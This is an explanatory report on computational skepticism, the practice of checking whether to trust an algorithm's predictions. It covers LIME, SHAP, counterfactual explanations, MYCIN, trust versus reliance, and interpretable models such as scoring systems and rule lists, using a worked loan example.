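# Computational skepticism: building systems that answer why a person should trust an algorithm's predictions

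## The question and where it comes from

Computational skepticism is the practice of building systems that help a person answer the question "Why should I trust an algorithm's predictions?" Nik Bear Brown named it in a seminar at Northeastern University, INFO 7375, and planned a student book alongside the seminar. The seminar originally dealt mostly with explanation tools, which are programs that show a person what a prediction was based on. A computational skeptic may well end up accepting a prediction, but wants a reason to accept it that wouldn't apply equally to a bad prediction.

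Brown's later syllabus is broader, with explanation as one step in a validation routine. Students examine the data a system learned from, its explanations, its bias (errors that harm some groups more than others), its resistance to attacks (inputs that someone has altered to force a mistake) and its uncertainty, and they work out when a person should override it. Brown's opening slides, *You are already superhuman at the wrong things*, set out a fifteen-week schedule that ends with presentations on what someone deploying a system needs to know beyond its performance scores. Before starting an exercise, each student writes down a prediction, which a tool timestamps and locks so that the student can't change it after seeing the outcome.

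The slides also list five supervisory skills, such as noticing that an output is implausible before checking it, and Brown asserts there, without giving evidence, that no AI can do any of them. The course hardly needs this claim, since somebody has to answer for acting on an output even if software turns out to be better at catching errors.

### Models, features and tests

Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender has records of past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to search for a formula that computes the outcome from the facts as reliably as possible. The resulting formula, with all its numbers fixed, is the trained model. The facts that go into it are its features, and its output for a new applicant is a prediction.

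Turning a prediction into a decision takes a further step. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what people want when they ask for a model they can understand, describes this step as a decision rule. For example, a spam filter discards a message once the model's confidence that it is spam passes some threshold. A lender may write such a rule for loans or leave the decision to a loan officer.

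The loan example used from here on has two features, the applicant's income and debt ratio (debt relative to income). The model gives one applicant a 0.70 probability of repaying, compared with an average of 0.50 across all applicants. The lender and applicant are fictional, and real credit models use more features. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, FICO's features include the debt ratio, the average age of a person's accounts and the number of late payments, and the company cites interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression.

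Even with two features, the officer could have different questions about the 0.70. Why did this income and debt ratio raise the figure from 0.50? Do about seven in ten applicants with this score repay? Is the income on the form correct? A good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered.

The usual way to evaluate a model is a held-out test. The developers set some of the records aside, train the model on the rest, and then measure its accuracy, which is the share of the set-aside records whose outcomes it predicts correctly. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training records, but not one that has learned a pattern peculiar to the whole collection, because the held-out records come from the same collection. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier, a model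 that sorts pictures into categories, might learn to label everything orange a basketball and would still score well on the held-out pictures.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Brown's syllabus illustrates the point with a fraud detection system that is 94% accurate but misses 61% of the costliest fraud. This is a teaching case, so the figures are not evidence of how real fraud systems perform, but the arithmetic is sound and easy to reconstruct.

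Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though missing a high-value fraud costs a bank more than wrongly flagging a small purchase. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are high-value frauds. A system that is right 94% of the time makes 600 mistakes. If it misses 61 of the 100 frauds, those misses lower its accuracy by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. Another system could catch all 100, make 61 extra mistakes on small, harmless purchases, and have the same accuracy. If those 100 were the only frauds, a program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

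*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model trained to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. But LIME, the paper's method for explaining a single prediction, showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers and were unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. When the headers were removed, the model relied on the names of frequent posters instead. The paper also mentions a medical dataset in which patient ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and test data.

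Weighting the fraud system's errors by their cost, or reporting the large frauds separately, is enough to expose its weakness without anyone looking inside the model. But rescoring the newsgroup classifier on the same held-out messages would not have exposed its weakness, however it was done, because the headers helped it there too. Someone had to look at what the classifier was using or test it on text from another source. Much of the disagreement over computational skepticism is about which of these two checks to use.

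### Earlier attempts at an answer

People asked computers for reasons long before models learned from data. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with rules its builders have gathered from specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, traces the program's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team saw that displaying the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking a question.

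The command became two, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, the program prints the rule it is working on. Under this rule, given the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again prints the higher-level goal, to identify the organism. HOW prints the grounds for a fact. Sometimes the user supplied the fact, and the reply is just "You said so", with the number of the question.

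MYCIN's explanations printed the rules it had used, so they could differ little from the actual computation, which later methods have struggled to match. But the program held no knowledge of why a rule was true, a weakness its builders noticed when they tried to teach with it. In the team's survey of 200 physicians, respondents rated high-quality explanation as the most important requirement for a consultation program. Yet clinicians never used MYCIN in routine care. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* suggests that this was because the program was a standalone system and its knowledge base took so much effort to maintain.

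Learned models brought the question back in a harder form, because they have no human-written rules to print. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, point out that a manager can follow a logistic regression and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators, but can't do so with a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of learned calculation. They wrote their review for the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched in 2016. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain and still predicted well, according to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019). The abbreviation XAI is older than the programme. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) finds it in a 2004 paper and reports that it became popular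 among researchers only after DARPA published on the subject.

DARPA's programme had a second aim concerning the people who would receive the explanations, and it proved difficult. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reviewed their own work in the programme and reported that subjects formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems, which were often hard to correct. Mueller and colleagues had already urged researchers to measure how well the person and the machine perform together, since neither one's performance alone shows whether an explanation helped.

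### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The word "trust" in the seminar's question can mean several things. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A loan officer might trust the lender's model in general and still doubt its 0.70 for an applicant who changed jobs last week.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* examines the word "trust" more closely. If trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability is unnecessary. But if trust means being comfortable with handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how often it is right. There is little downside to handing control to a model that makes mistakes only where people do too, but a model that makes mistakes any person would avoid still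 needs a supervisor.

In this report, trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that attitude. Either can change without the other. The lender, for example, could raise its officers' trust with a more attractive screen, without changing the model. For this reason, the statistician David Spiegelhalter adopted the philosopher Onora O'Neill's advice that organisations should not aim to increase trust. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018) presented this advice to a conference of machine-learning researchers.

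Reliance is whether a person follows a prediction or sets it aside, and it need not match trust. An officer with forty files to review may follow a model she distrusts, while another may trust the model but overrule it out of sympathy for the applicant.

A person can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. If the officer takes the 0.70 as a forecast of repayment, lends, and the applicant defaults, she has overrelied on a wrong prediction. Underreliance would be rejecting a correct prediction and refusing an applicant who would have repaid. This second error is harder to detect because a refused loan leaves no record of repayment. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes people refusing algorithms that are almost always right, and quotes researchers who think society loses a lot as a result. Appropriate reliance means following the right predictions and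 rejecting the wrong ones. It is hard to measure because even an exactly correct 0.70 probability of repayment allows for three defaults in ten.

An aid that only makes people follow the model more often will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. MYCIN's builders wanted explanations partly to persuade people, but a persuasive explanation helps only when the prediction is right.

### Five answers

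Researchers have given five main answers to the question of why a person should trust a prediction:

- Explain the prediction: a separate method works out, after training, what moved this applicant from 0.50 to 0.70, as Ribeiro and colleagues propose.
- Use a model that can be read: the lender chooses a formula simple enough for the officer to follow from income and debt ratio to the 0.70.
- State how likely the prediction is to be right: *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), for instance, derives a "trust score" for each prediction from where the case lies in relation to other data.
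- Rely on tested performance: Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that the justification for believing an algorithm can come from outside its workings, and *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.
- Let the person check the answer: the officer compares the income on the form with a payslip, or a refused applicant contests a false premise behind the refusal.

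Answers to this question differ on six points. The first is whether feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the prediction, accurately describe the model. The second is whether the reasons a language model writes for its answer match how it got there. The third, a theoretical question, is what an explanation or a confidence score can add to a decision once the person has the prediction. The fourth, studied in experiments, is whether people who see explanations rely on the right predictions or just on more predictions. The fifth, also studied in experiments, is whether confidence figures, cited sources or a forced pause for reflection work better than explanations. The sixth is whether findings from study volunteers apply to professionals, or to systems in daily use.

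## Explaining a single prediction after the fact

A lender can train whatever model predicts best and use a separate program to explain each applicant's score afterwards. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. People mostly want one for a black box, a model whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose workings they can't follow. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for producing feature attributions. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the applicant's details that would have altered the outcome.

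### Why explain a model instead of simplifying it

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for explanation methods that work on any model. They note that some tasks need complicated models. To judge whether a sentence is positive, for example, a model has to handle a vocabulary far too large for a short list of rules, as well as phrases like "not bad". Developers who insist on a model that people can read may have to give up accuracy.

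A separate explanation method removes that constraint. It also lets the lender replace its model without teaching its officers to read a new kind of explanation, and compare two candidate models using the same kind of explanation. The explanation can use ordinary words even if the model works on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words but mean nothing to a reader. Its length can suit the reader's patience, which varies a lot. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked through 29,050.

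The rest of the case is that people can judge an explanation using what they already know. In Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, a podcast interview, Marco Tulio Ribeiro pointed out that the name "Keith" appeared in 12% of the atheism messages in the newsgroup data, while no Keith posted to the Christianity group. A person who knows a little about religion can see that "Keith" is a bad sign of atheism without understanding machine learning.

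Such an explanation helps most when a bad reason is easy to recognize. Income and debt ratio are sensible factors in a loan decision, so an officer learns little from an explanation that names them about whether the model weighs them properly. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that law or ethics may require an exact explanation in some fields, and that a readable model may be preferable where it predicts just as well.

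### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Local" means that the method describes the model only around one case, where even a complicated model may behave simply. To explain why a classifier assigned a message to the atheism group, a LIME program takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "Atheism".
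3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a small linear model to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. These amounts are the explanation.

For a picture, the program greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a case x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

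ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the original model and G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. The program looks for the g in G that makes the sum in the brackets smallest. L measures how badly g imitates f. In the linear version, L adds up the squared differences between their outputs over all the altered copies, weighted by πₓ so that nearby copies count more. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, it is infinite if g uses more than a set number of words, which rules out longer explanations. Without this penalty, the best imitation might use hundreds of words.

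The loan model has only two features, so the whole procedure fits in a table. "Hidden" means the model doesn't receive this applicant's value for the feature. The weights are made up for the example and halve with each hidden feature.

| Income | Debt ratio | Model's prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | known | 0.70 | 1 |
| hidden | known | 0.65 | 1/2 |
| known | hidden | 0.60 | 1/2 |
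| hidden | hidden | 0.50 | 1/4 |

With no complexity penalty, the best-fitting linear model starts at 0.522 and adds 0.067 for income and 0.117 for debt ratio, for a total of 0.706. This is slightly more than the 0.70 predicted by the model being explained. No linear model can match all four rows, because income adds 0.10 when the debt ratio is hidden but only 0.05 when it is known. The explanation also depends on how steeply the weights fall, which whoever runs LIME has to choose. If all four rows counted equally, income would get 0.075 and debt ratio 0.125. If the weights fell very steeply, income would approach 0.05 and debt ratio 0.10.

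One way to check a LIME explanation is to delete the words it highlights and run the classifier again. In an example from the online introduction *LIME*, a classifier gives a message a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism group, and the explanation attributes 0.26 of this to the header words "Host" and "NNTP". Deleting both words should leave 0.31, and the classifier's new output is close to that. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words each prediction used. The explanations recovered more than 90% of those words, but researchers disagree about how accurate attributions are for models that people can't interpret directly.

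LIME can't explain some model behaviour, whatever weights it assigns. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the picture is responsible, so an explanation made of patches can't express the reason.

### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his solution to models, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

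The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. The loan example has two orders:

- If income comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.60 and so adds 0.10. Debt ratio then raises it to 0.70 and adds another 0.10.
- If debt ratio comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.65 and adds 0.15. Income then adds 0.05.

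Income's average is (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075, and debt ratio's is (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. They sum to 0.20, the difference between 0.50 and 0.70.

For a model with M features, the number for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features this is always 1/2, which gives the plain averages above.

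Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the user has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. The contributions and the starting value sum to the prediction. A feature missing from the case gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the sum, as the 0.706 shows, but Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's fitting procedure return the Shapley values. The new weights are infinite for the rows with all features known or all hidden, which forces the linear model to give exactly 0.70 and 0.50 there.

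The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at 20 features, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

A sum can also hide how features interact. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 online participants to explain a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the other methods tested. But "fever 1, cough 1" does not show that the patient would have scored higher without the cough.

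The formula leaves open what the model should receive in place of an absent feature, since most models can't process a form with a blank in it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices:

- Marginal: fill the gap with values from other people's records, ignoring what is known about this applicant.
- Conditional: fill it with values typical of people who share this applicant's known features.
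- Single reference: fill it with one fixed value, such as the average.

The choice between marginal and conditional filling can change which features get credit. Suppose another loan model used only the debt ratio, but gave the same score of 0.70 against an average of 0.50. With marginal filling, income gets 0 and debt ratio gets 0.20. Suppose also that people with this applicant's income tend to have low debt ratios, so that their average score is 0.60. With conditional filling, knowing the income alone raises the expected prediction from 0.50 to 0.60, so income gets 0.05, even though the model doesn't use it, and debt ratio gets 0.15.

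Both results are calculated correctly. Marginal filling describes what the formula uses, while conditional filling describes what each fact reveals about the output. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent, and debt ratio can hardly be independent of income, which is part of its definition. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling but then assume independence in some of their practical approximations. A SHAP value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the absent features.

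### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about how the 0.70 divides up than about what would have secured the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling applicants that. In the paper's example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. This explanation doesn't require the lender to reveal its model or the applicant to understand it.

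Suppose the lender approves loans only at scores of 0.75 and above, so the applicant, who scores 0.70, is refused. The applicant earns £40,000 and owes £12,000, a debt ratio of 30%. Suppose also that the score would rise to 0.75 with either an income of £44,000 and the same debt ratio, or a debt ratio of 24% and the same income.

To find the smaller change, the lender has to compare pounds with percentage points. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If this is £8,000 for income and 10 percentage points for debt ratio, the income change comes to 0.5 and the debt ratio change to 0.6, so the lender would tell the applicant about the income change.

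For a model with many features, a program searches for the altered applicant x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here y′ is the target score, 0.75, and d adds up the scaled changes to all the features. The program keeps raising λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the altered applicant's score is close enough. Adding up the sizes of the changes, instead of their squares, favours changing one or two features a lot over changing all of them a little, which makes the result easier to describe.

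The definition holds every other feature constant, which can make the advice unrealistic. If the applicant's pay rises to £44,000 and the debt stays at £12,000, the debt ratio falls to about 27%. Keeping the ratio at 30%, as the counterfactual assumes, would mean borrowing another £1,200. An ordinary pay rise would therefore probably help more than the counterfactual suggests. Wachter and colleagues recommend calculating linked changes together where this matters, and offering several counterfactuals in case the closest one requires a change the applicant can't make.

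The search can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With their first distance measure, the search produced a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and a race of 0.3 for another, in data that recorded white as 0 and black as 1. They then rescaled the features and allowed only the two recorded values for race. The counterfactuals now changed black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that doesn't change race wouldn't show that a prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one of many changes that could alter the outcome.

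### What people noticed in the 2016 experiments

The paper that introduced LIME provides early evidence that people can spot a model's bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

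The subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again.

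| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs a second time. And because the classifier was bad by design, any loss of trust counted as a success. The experiment can't show whether the same explanations would have helped students keep trusting a good classifier.

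For another experiment, the researchers recruited people without training in machine learning through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants chose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The researchers had trained one on the original messages and the other on the same messages with many of the misleading words removed. The original version was more accurate on held-out messages, at 94.0% against 88.6%. But on a new collection of 1,638 web pages about Christianity and atheism, it scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.

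Participants saw up to six documents, with explanations of up to six words from each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with a simpler explanation method, and random documents with documents chosen to cover many important words. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. All four groups were good at picking the cleaned version, and the group that saw LIME explanations of documents chosen for coverage did best.

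Explanations were thus a better guide than held-out accuracy. But every participant saw some kind of explanation, so nobody knows how well they would have judged from the documents and predictions alone.

Untrained participants could also repair the original classifier. They marked words that seemed irrelevant, the researchers retrained the classifier without those words, and new participants repeated the exercise. Three rounds took under 11 minutes of a participant's time in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. In all of these experiments, participants judged a whole model. Many later experiments have examined the harder question of whether explanations help people decide which individual predictions to follow.

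### In defence of imperfect explanations

Critics object that a post-hoc explanation comes from a second program, which may not match what the model did. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) calls such methods the dominant approach to opaque models, but argues that they approximate a system's outputs without describing its reasoning. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes a stronger objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the model.

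Oh (2024) replies in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that scientists routinely learn from simplified models. An explanation can be useful if it is true within limits that its users have stated and checked, a condition Oh calls "bounded factivity". For example, a feature attribution for a diagnostic model might suggest that some biological mechanism matters in a disease. Researchers can then test that idea against other evidence and use the results to decide what to examine in the model next. The defence covers only explanations that match the model reasonably well. Oh excludes methods that do no better than chance, so the argument doesn't support an attribution method that fails a test of its accuracy.

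Hatherley and colleagues also compare models with human experts, who often reconstruct their reasons afterwards. Oh makes the same comparison, citing studies in which what experts attended to didn't match the reasons they gave. If people accept a doctor's judgement on those terms, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. But the comparison is a better reason to trust the prediction than to trust the explanation. As Oh says, people accept expert judgement because it has proved reliable, and a good record would count just as much if the doctor gave no reasons.

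Hatherley and colleagues also argue, more practically, that even an approximate explanation may help a doctor predict how the output would change if the patient's details were different, and so judge how much weight to give it. They add that a good justification needn't be the actual reason for a decision, but they admit that this has a drawback. In their example, a manager turns down a project for lack of money when the real worry is that it would affect the manager's own role. The lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, if an applicant were told that the reason was their debt ratio when the model had really used something else, improving the ratio wouldn't change the decision.

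Oh later narrowed the defence in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026). Oh and Jin consider the best case, in which the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly. They argue that even this wouldn't show how the world works. A test of the model compares its predictions with outcomes, and a test of the explanation compares it with the model, but neither examines what produces the outcomes. The explanation can at most suggest a hypothesis, and they hold that even a hypothesis needs outside support, such as an existing theory or a way to test it.

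Suppose the loan model forecasts very well and the debt ratio does contribute 0.125. People with high debt ratios may default because the repayments strain their budgets, or insecure work may cause both the debts and the defaults. The model and its explanation could be identical in both cases, so the lender would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what happened to borrowers who got help with their debts. If insecure work is the cause, an applicant who pays off a debt will get a higher score without becoming more likely to repay the loan.

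## Using a model that a person can read

A lender can choose a model that people can understand without a second program to explain it. Researchers call a model inherently interpretable if its builders restrict its form so that a person can follow how it computes each prediction. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use these models, instead of trying to explain black boxes, wherever a bad prediction can do serious harm.

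### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin starts from the objection that Hatherley and colleagues quoted, that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the loan officer can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the officer can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Her conclusion about the black box is weaker than the one about the explanation, since the officer might have other reasons to trust the black box, such as its record.

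An explanation can always match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that including race helped to reproduce them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula containing race could reproduce scores that COMPAS had computed without it.

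A readable model also makes it easier to take account of facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person, so if staff mistype 1% of the entries, well over half of the forms will contain a mistake. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS is probably simple enough for people to follow, but the company keeps it secret.

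### Scoring systems, rule lists and additive models

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a probability. Doctors have written hundreds of these by hand, and a criminologist published one for parole in 1928. A made-up version for the loan example could look like this:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of £35,000 or more | +1 |
| Income of £60,000 or more | +1 more |
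| Debt ratio below 35% | +1 |
| Debt ratio below 20% | +1 more |
| Debt ratio of 50% or more | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of repaying | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The second table comes from the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), which also fits an example Rudin gives for predicting arrests. The applicant gets one point for an income of £40,000 and one for a debt ratio of 30%, which gives a probability of 73%. The lender requires a probability of at least 75%, so it refuses the loan.

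The officer can see the whole calculation, and she doesn't need to run a counterfactual search to see what would change the result. A debt ratio below 20% would add a third point and raise the probability to 88%. On this income, that means owing less than £8,000 instead of £12,000. Because the table has no row for employment, she also knows that the applicant's change of job last week didn't affect the score. The drawback of such a simple model is that the probability jumps at each threshold. If the applicant's debt ratio were 35% instead of 34%, the probability would fall from 73% to 50%.

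People used to choose the points by judgement or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, which Rudin says tends to lose accuracy. Newer algorithms search directly for the whole-number points that predict best, with a penalty for each extra row.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

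- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list has true and false alarm rates similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object to that.

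Critics of readable models point out that a long enough rule list is no easier to follow than a black box. Rudin blames older algorithms, which add conditions one at a time and might use 200 where five would predict as well. CORELS instead looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, each additional rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute. But if a pattern needs many rules, the penalty will exclude some of them and make the list less accurate.

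An additive model has one curve for each feature. For the loan it would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio)

where p is the probability of repaying, b is a fixed starting value, and f₁ and f₂ are curves that the algorithm learns from the data. The officer reads one height off each curve and adds them up. The scoring system above is an additive model whose curves are staircases.

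Curves let the model follow patterns that a straight line can't. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives an example from criminal justice, where the risk of another arrest falls as people get older and then levels off. A linear model has to change its score by the same amount for each year of age. But an additive model can't make the effect of income depend on the debt ratio unless its builders add a term for the pair.

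In 2018 FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model and won a prize. Rudin, who was on that team, reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

### Why a simple model may predict just as well

Results like this need an explanation, because a more flexible model ought to be able to find more patterns. Rudin's explanation begins with the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that predict about equally well on the same data. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*,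 define it as

R = { h in H : error(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(h*) }

Here H is the family of models being considered, h* is the most accurate of them, and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate, as a fraction of h*'s error. If the best loan model is wrong 20% of the time and ε is 0.05, the set contains every model in H that is wrong at most 21% of the time.

Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that a person can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives a formal version of this argument. For example, if a wiggly curve fits the data well, many slightly different curves fit nearly as well, and if there are enough of these, some will be smoother. The proof assumes that simple models can come close to the complicated ones. If they can't, even a large set may contain no readable model. A smoother model also isn't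 always readable, and finding a good simple model can be computationally hard even when one exists.

Noise is one reason why Rashomon sets are often large. If two borrowers have the same income and debt ratio, and one repays while the other defaults, no formula using only those features can be right about both. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that with noisy data, complicated models do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones. A larger share of these simpler models then performs close to the best. They name lending, healthcare, education and criminal justice as areas where this share is often large.

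For the same reason, explaining a black box can be harder than replacing it. Real repayments are noisy, which leaves room for many good models. A black box's scores usually have no such noise, because it always gives the same application the same score. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that a simple imitation of a chosen black box will generally lose accuracy, while a simple model of the real outcomes doesn't have to. The scoring table could therefore forecast repayment as well as the lender's original model and still explain that model poorly.

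### The dispute over accuracy

Evidence that readable models can be as accurate as complicated ones goes back to Breiman's paper. He believed that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, replied that his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy data in tables. Rudin thinks Breiman missed this because he compared black boxes only with linear models and with decision trees from a 1984 algorithm.

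Her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid from old, messy records. The algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions that they could then correct. Comparing algorithms on the same fixed data does not measure this benefit.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's group or, in Hoadley's case, from a company that sells scorecards. Other researchers who favour readable models are less confident. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* that people still often have to choose between a readable model with limited performance and a black box. But Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, describes readable models as still competitive in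 credit scoring, where American law also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal.

Li nevertheless thinks that most readable models lose accuracy, and proposes having a language model write explanations that then guide its predictions. The method improved accuracy in three applications, including predicting which customers would leave. But Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the patterns in the data, whether or not it describes how the language model computed its answer. The method therefore doesn't provide the kind of model that Rudin wants.

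Rudin's claim is also narrower than her title suggests. She accepts that complicated neural networks dominate work on images and language, which she classes as problems with little noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more flexible model can keep improving. She had earlier pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as a bird's head with the head of a known sparrow. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, but harder to train.

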